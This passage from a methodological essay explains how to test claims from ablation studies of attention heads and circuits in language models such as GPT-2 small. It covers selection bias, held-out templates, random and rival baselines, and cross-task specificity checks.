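Nine changes out of 100 is also small compared with switching to a new template, which replaces all 100 prompts. Raising p extends the guarantee but leaves less data for each search. For greater-than, Anani and colleagues set p to 0.99 and certified the circuit against 50 changes. With 100 prompts, each run at that setting keeps one prompt on average, and more than a third would keep none unless the procedure excludes empty runs. The certificate then comes from a vote among circuits that were each found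 on one or two prompts.

Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. On new IOI prompts of the same kind, a certified circuit with 12.9% of the model's edges always gave the right answer, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30% to do the same. But Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the most accurate one for each task, breaking ties in favour of the smaller circuit. Some of the difference in size may come from that choice.

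### Choosing among thousands of components

The same kind of bias affects any search for important components. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had an effect and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 1,600 would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With normally distributed errors, an edge's estimated effect must then be about 4.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. For the model's 144 attention heads, the threshold is about 3.6.

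The correction limits false discoveries, but it doesn't stop the largest measured effect from being an overestimate. Suppose all 144 heads have a true mean drop of 0.1, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.13. The largest of the 144 estimates will be about 0.44 on average, more than four times the true value. That head ranks first mostly because its error happened to be large and positive. A bootstrap interval calculated for that head alone would be centred on the inflated value.

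The remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and estimate its effect on another. In the IOI design, a researcher could choose the head using three of the exploration templates and estimate its effect on the other three, without using the reserved prompts. Randomly assigning individual prompts to the two sets would remove less of the bias, because both sets would share every template.

Anani and colleagues use both safeguards. They use a first batch of runs to guess whether each component belongs in the circuit, test the guess on a fresh batch, and divide the permitted failure rate of 0.001 by the number of components. The correction adds relatively few runs here. To certify an edge at τ = 0.90 when all n runs agree, 0.9ⁿ must fall below the permitted rate, which takes 66 runs for one edge and 165 when testing all 32,491. The fresh runs delete from the same 100 prompts, so the 99.9%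 confidence accounts for chance in the deletions but not in the original choice of prompts.

### What the computation costs

Exact ablation of attention heads is practical in a small model. In GPT-2 small, each IOI prompt takes one ordinary run, one run on the counterfactual prompt and 144 runs that each ablate one head, so 200 prompts take 29,200 runs. That is few enough that there is little reason to accept the errors of a gradient method.

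Exact ablation of every edge on 200 prompts takes about 13 million runs, at two runs per edge and prompt. EAP needs only 600 passes for the same prompts because, as Wu and colleagues note, it scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. EAP-IG and CEAP need more passes because they repeat the gradient calculation at every step.

Resampling adds almost no computing time if the researcher saves the scores for each prompt, since each new resample only requires new averages. When Anani and colleagues measured this on an image classifier, repeating the full search 1,000 times took 1,007 seconds, but the whole procedure took only 2.4 seconds with saved scores.

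A cheap screen followed by exact checks combines the two approaches:

1. Score every edge with a gradient method, averaging within each template. Keep the edges with the largest scores in any template, say 300 in all, so that an edge that matters under only one wording isn't lost.
2. Add 100 edges drawn at random from the rest.
3. Ablate these 400 edges exactly on 200 fresh prompts, spread over as many templates as possible.

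The last step takes 160,000 runs, just over 1% of the number needed to ablate every edge. It removes the gradient error from the reported effects, and using fresh prompts removes the bias from choosing the top scores.

The random edges show how much the screen may have missed. If five of the 100 have large effects, the screen has probably missed about 1,600 such edges among the 32,191 it rejected. Even if none do, the 95% upper limit on the missed share is about 3%, or nearly 1,000 edges. Tripling the random sample and still finding none would lower that limit to about 320 edges. A screen like this can therefore support the claim that particular edges matter, but ruling out the rest takes a much larger random sample.

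## Testing the claim on new prompts and other tasks

By this stage, a researcher has identified a component or circuit and estimated its average effect, with an interval around it, from prompts they also used to develop the claim. The remaining tests use new prompts and other tasks, and each failure narrows the claim differently.

| Result, in the order of testing | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
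| The effect disappears when new words fill the same templates | The first result was luck, or it depended on particular words |
| The effect survives new words but disappears in new templates | The claim holds for the original templates, not for the task |
| The effect survives in new templates, but random components of the same kind do as much damage | The model is fragile, and these components aren't special |
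| The components beat random ones, but their loss damages other tasks as much | The task needs these components, but so do other tasks |
| The components beat random ones, and other tasks suffer much less | The components are specific to this task, compared with the other tasks tested |

### Fix the claim first

Before opening the reserved prompts, the researcher should write down which components to ablate, what will replace them, how to measure the effect, and what result would count as a failure. For head 9.9, the researcher might predict that ablation will lower the logit difference by at least 0.5 in every reserved template.

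*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that if a claim misses a numerical bar set in advance, a researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. If the drop in one template were 0.2, a researcher with no bar could still write that the head "contributes" there. A researcher who revises the claim after seeing the result needs fresh prompts to test the new version, because the reserved prompts influenced it.

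The test should stay the same too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) varied how it scored circuits on validation prompts, but it compared circuits of equal size and always used the same procedure on separate test prompts. Any difference in test scores then had to come from the circuits.

The code also needs checking, because a bug affects old and new prompts alike. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a bug in an existing program for zeroing heads in GPT-2 small. The 12 heads in a layer compute separate outputs, which a matrix then mixes into one vector for the residual stream. The program zeroed a head-sized slice of the mixed vector, where each number could contain contributions from all 12 heads. On a copying task, the effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those from correct code (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most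 important heads did not overlap. New prompts of the same kind would probably have reproduced the wrong list.

### New words, then new templates

With correct code, Huang tested whether the most important heads stayed important when the words changed. Each prompt listed four random words and then repeated the first three, as in "river table green stone. river table green", where the right continuation is "stone". Before measuring any effects, Huang split 200 such prompts in half. He used the first half only to choose the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word.

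On the second half, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so the choice of heads didn't depend on the particular words. But every prompt had the same form, so the result supports a claim only about this template, not about copying in general.

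The next step is to test the claim on the reserved templates. The IOI design has only three. If the effect varies between templates as much as before, a mean drop of 1.0 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 2 with three templates, compared with about 0.7 to 1.3 with ten. Testing three templates can reveal a wording under which the head does nothing, but three are too few to confirm the size of the average effect.

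It therefore makes sense to report the result for each reserved template separately. If the head passes in two and fails in the third, the researcher should look for what the third lacks and write more templates that differ only in that feature. For a whole circuit, the equivalent check is to run it on other variants of the task, as Rai and colleagues did with their 136 pairs.

#### An early example

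In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested attention heads on a second dataset. They also zeroed heads one at a time in a translation model. Among the 96 heads in the attention layers that read the source sentence, removing a head changed translation quality significantly in only eight cases, and quality improved in four of those eight.

Michel and colleagues cautioned that these results came from one rather small test set, so they repeated the ablations on text from a different domain. They did the same with a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In both models, the effects of removing each head on one dataset had a correlation above 0.5 with the effects on the other, and the heads with the largest effects on one tended to have the same effect on the other. They took this as a sign that the most important heads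 are "universally" important.

That word overstates the evidence. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the effects. The second dataset also used the same task as the first, so the experiment couldn't show whether these heads matter for anything other than translation or comparing sentences.

### Random components as a comparison

A large effect on new prompts may only show that removing any component badly hurts the model's performance. To check this, the researcher ablates the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type, preferably from the same layers, since ablating heads in some layers does more damage than ablating heads in others.

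Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.412 for the chosen heads. Another 1,000 sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set but included none of the chosen heads, and ablating these lowered it by 0.051 on average. None of the 2,000 sets caused as large a drop as the chosen heads.

If k of B random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

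p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

Here k is 0 and B is 1,000, so p is about 0.001 for each comparison. When a single head is ablated, comparing it only with other heads in the same layer can't give a p-value this small. Layer 9 of GPT-2 small has only 11 heads besides 9.9, so even if all of them had smaller effects, p would be 1/12, or about 0.08. In that case, listing the effects of all 12 heads is more informative.

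Huang's comparison required no extra model runs because it averaged the effects of zeroing heads one at a time. It can't show what happens when all five are zeroed together, which matters if some heads compensate for the loss of others. Testing a claim about a group requires ablating all its heads together, and doing the same for each random group.

#### When no good control is left

A circuit can be so large that the rest of the model has too few similar components for a fair comparison. Li and Subramani compared each task's circuit with a random set of components from the rest of the model, matched in size and mix of types. But the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set. The set has to use more attention heads instead, which are much smaller, so the circuit may look more important than it is.

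#### Rivals that aren't random

Random heads are also a weak baseline, and a stronger one uses components that could plausibly explain the result. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two explanations of how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Function vector heads carry an internal signal that represents the task.

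The claim was about learning tasks in general, so Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to identify the function vector heads and 19 others to measure the damage from ablation, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, which seemed to confirm that the induction heads mattered.

However, some of those induction heads also scored highly as function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left these out, ablating the remaining induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as ablating random heads. When they instead left out the function vector heads that also scored highly as induction heads, ablating the remaining function vector heads still did a lot of damage. A comparison with random heads alone would have attributed to induction heads an effect that came mostly from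 heads that scored highly as both.

The result also depended on how researchers measured learning from context. Some earlier work used how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Both results can be right, because the two measures capture different abilities.

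### The same components on other tasks

Researchers have to ablate a component on other tasks to find out whether its role is specific to IOI. Suppose an MLP block converts the words into a form that all later layers rely on. Ablating it ruins IOI with any names and in any template, and does far more damage than ablating a random component. It would also ruin addition, but a researcher who tested only IOI prompts wouldn't see this. They could conclude that the block identifies indirect objects, and testing more IOI prompts would only make them more confident.

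Li and Subramani did this with the circuits from their study of reuse, which covered six tasks in five models. They ablated every task's circuit on every task, using 200 new prompts per task. For task A, they calculated

specificity gap = drop on A from ablating A's circuit − mean drop on A from ablating the other five circuits.

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 40 on average, the gap is 20 points. A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the others do. These are the averages over all tasks and models:

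| Parts in the circuit | Attribution method | Gap with zero ablation (points) | Gap with mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Ablating an EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy more than ablating its control of random components, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by almost the same amount as ablating another task's circuit. The RelP average of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, with gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

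This could partly be a floor effect. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so if ablating any of the circuits brings accuracy close to zero on every task, the gap will be small even if the circuits differ. But Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into the components they share and those that belong to only one. On every task except addition, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

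The neuron circuits were far more specific, but ablating the IOI circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. A follow-up in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active units. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI prompts' circuits left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the components that recur across a task's prompts can therefore pick out those that represent the shared template instead of those that compute the answer.

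Ablating smaller parts of a model doesn't guarantee that only the target task is affected either. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating groups of features for facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100% in most tests on other material, but ablating the groups for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on all tasks, to as low as 62–73%.

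Huang's five copying heads had a similar problem. Zeroing them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.139 more on copying than on addition, where the implied average drop was still about 0.27. The difference was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly so (p = 0.078). In a larger, preplanned rerun with 500 prompts, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims only that the heads affect copying more than matched controls do, not that they are specific to copying.

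Addition was also a poor comparison task, because GPT-2 small got all 200 problems wrong. Ablation couldn't lower its accuracy any further, and the log-probability measured the model's confidence in answers it wouldn't have given anyway. The comparison task should be one that the model can do.

#### Claims that cover several tasks

If a claim covers several tasks, removing the components should affect all of them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble a target such as aphasia, as judged by a classifier. For each of nine combinations of model and target, the researchers found one set using a task about Cinderella and another using a task about a sandwich. Only one of the 18 sets reached its target on both tasks. In seven of the nine combinations, the two sets shared heads, but removing only the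 shared heads never reached the target on either task. Each of the other 17 sets therefore supports a claim about only one task, even if it shares heads with the set found using the other task.

### The transistors that stopped one game

Testing only a few tasks can also make a general-purpose part look specialised. Neuroscientists have long inferred what brain regions do from the effects of damage. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this method on a simulation of a processor that engineers fully understand, from an early Atari games console. They disabled its 3,510 transistors of one type, one at a time, by fixing each in its "on" state, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

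| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the second row pass every test described so far, and each is necessary for only one of the three games. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from this that the processor has "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and the result for a given transistor is unlikely to carry over to other games. One game may have needed an operation that the other two didn't use before their first frame.

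The analogy with language models is loose, since engineers designed the processor and losing one transistor often stops it completely. But tests on six language tasks can lead to the same mistake. If only one of the six involves arithmetic, a component that handles numbers in any setting will look specific to addition.

Jonas and Kording argue that such experiments would be more meaningful if each behaviour isolated one kind of computation. For a language model, this means choosing comparison tasks that differ from the original in one step. IOI requires the model to choose between two names and then copy one. A task that only requires copying a name from a list would show whether head 9.9 matters when the model doesn't have to choose, which a comparison with addition couldn't show.

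### Rewriting the claim

A researcher who has run only the apple sentence might write:

> Head 9.9 identifies the indirect object in GPT-2 small.

The table uses invented numbers to show what further tests might find. The last column divides the drop by the model's score before ablation, so that tasks with different measures are easier to compare.

| Test | Mean drop | Share of starting score |
|---|---|---|
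| The apple sentence | 1.2 | 33% |
| Six exploration templates | 1.0 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4) | 28% |
| The same templates with new names | 1.0 | 28% |
| Two new templates that join the names with "and" | 0.9 and 0.8 | 25% and 22% |
| One new template with "[X] met [Y]" | 0.2 | 6% |
| The other 11 heads in layer 9, on the exploration templates | 0.7 for one head, below 0.1 for the rest | 19%, below 3% |
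| Copying a name from a list | 1.5 | 30% |
| Greater-than | 0.01 | 1% |

The prediction was a drop of at least 0.5 in every reserved template, so it failed in the "met" template. The researcher can't yet blame the missing "and", because that template also differs from the others in other ways. The list task rules out a role specific to indirect objects, since the head matters about as much when there is no indirect object to find. The claim should now read:

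In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 contributes to tasks that require copying a name. Replacing the head's output with the output it produces on a prompt that repeats the other name lowered the logit difference by 1.0 on average (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4) in six indirect object identification (IOI) templates that join the names with "and". The drop was similar with new names and in two new templates of this kind, but only 0.2 in one template that introduced the names separately. One other head in the same layer also had a large effect. A similar ablation reduced the model's score when it copied names from a list, but barely affected its performance on the greater-than task.

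This version is longer and less impressive, but a reader can see where it applies and how to prove it wrong.

Readers need the same information from any ablation paper. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend that auditors check for tests on held-out data, comparisons with null baselines, and reports of cases where the method failed. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A missing item doesn't make a finding false, but it limits what the finding can support. The facts to look for are:

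1. the exact components, and whether the researchers ablated them separately or together;
2. the replacement, and which prompts supplied it;
3. the measure, and the model's score before ablation;
4. the number of templates as well as the number of prompts, and the rule for excluding prompts;
5. whether the prompts used to measure the effect are separate from those used to choose the components;
6. the results for each template, including those where the effect was small or reversed;
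7. the effect of ablating matched random components;
8. the effect of the same ablation on other tasks that the model can do.
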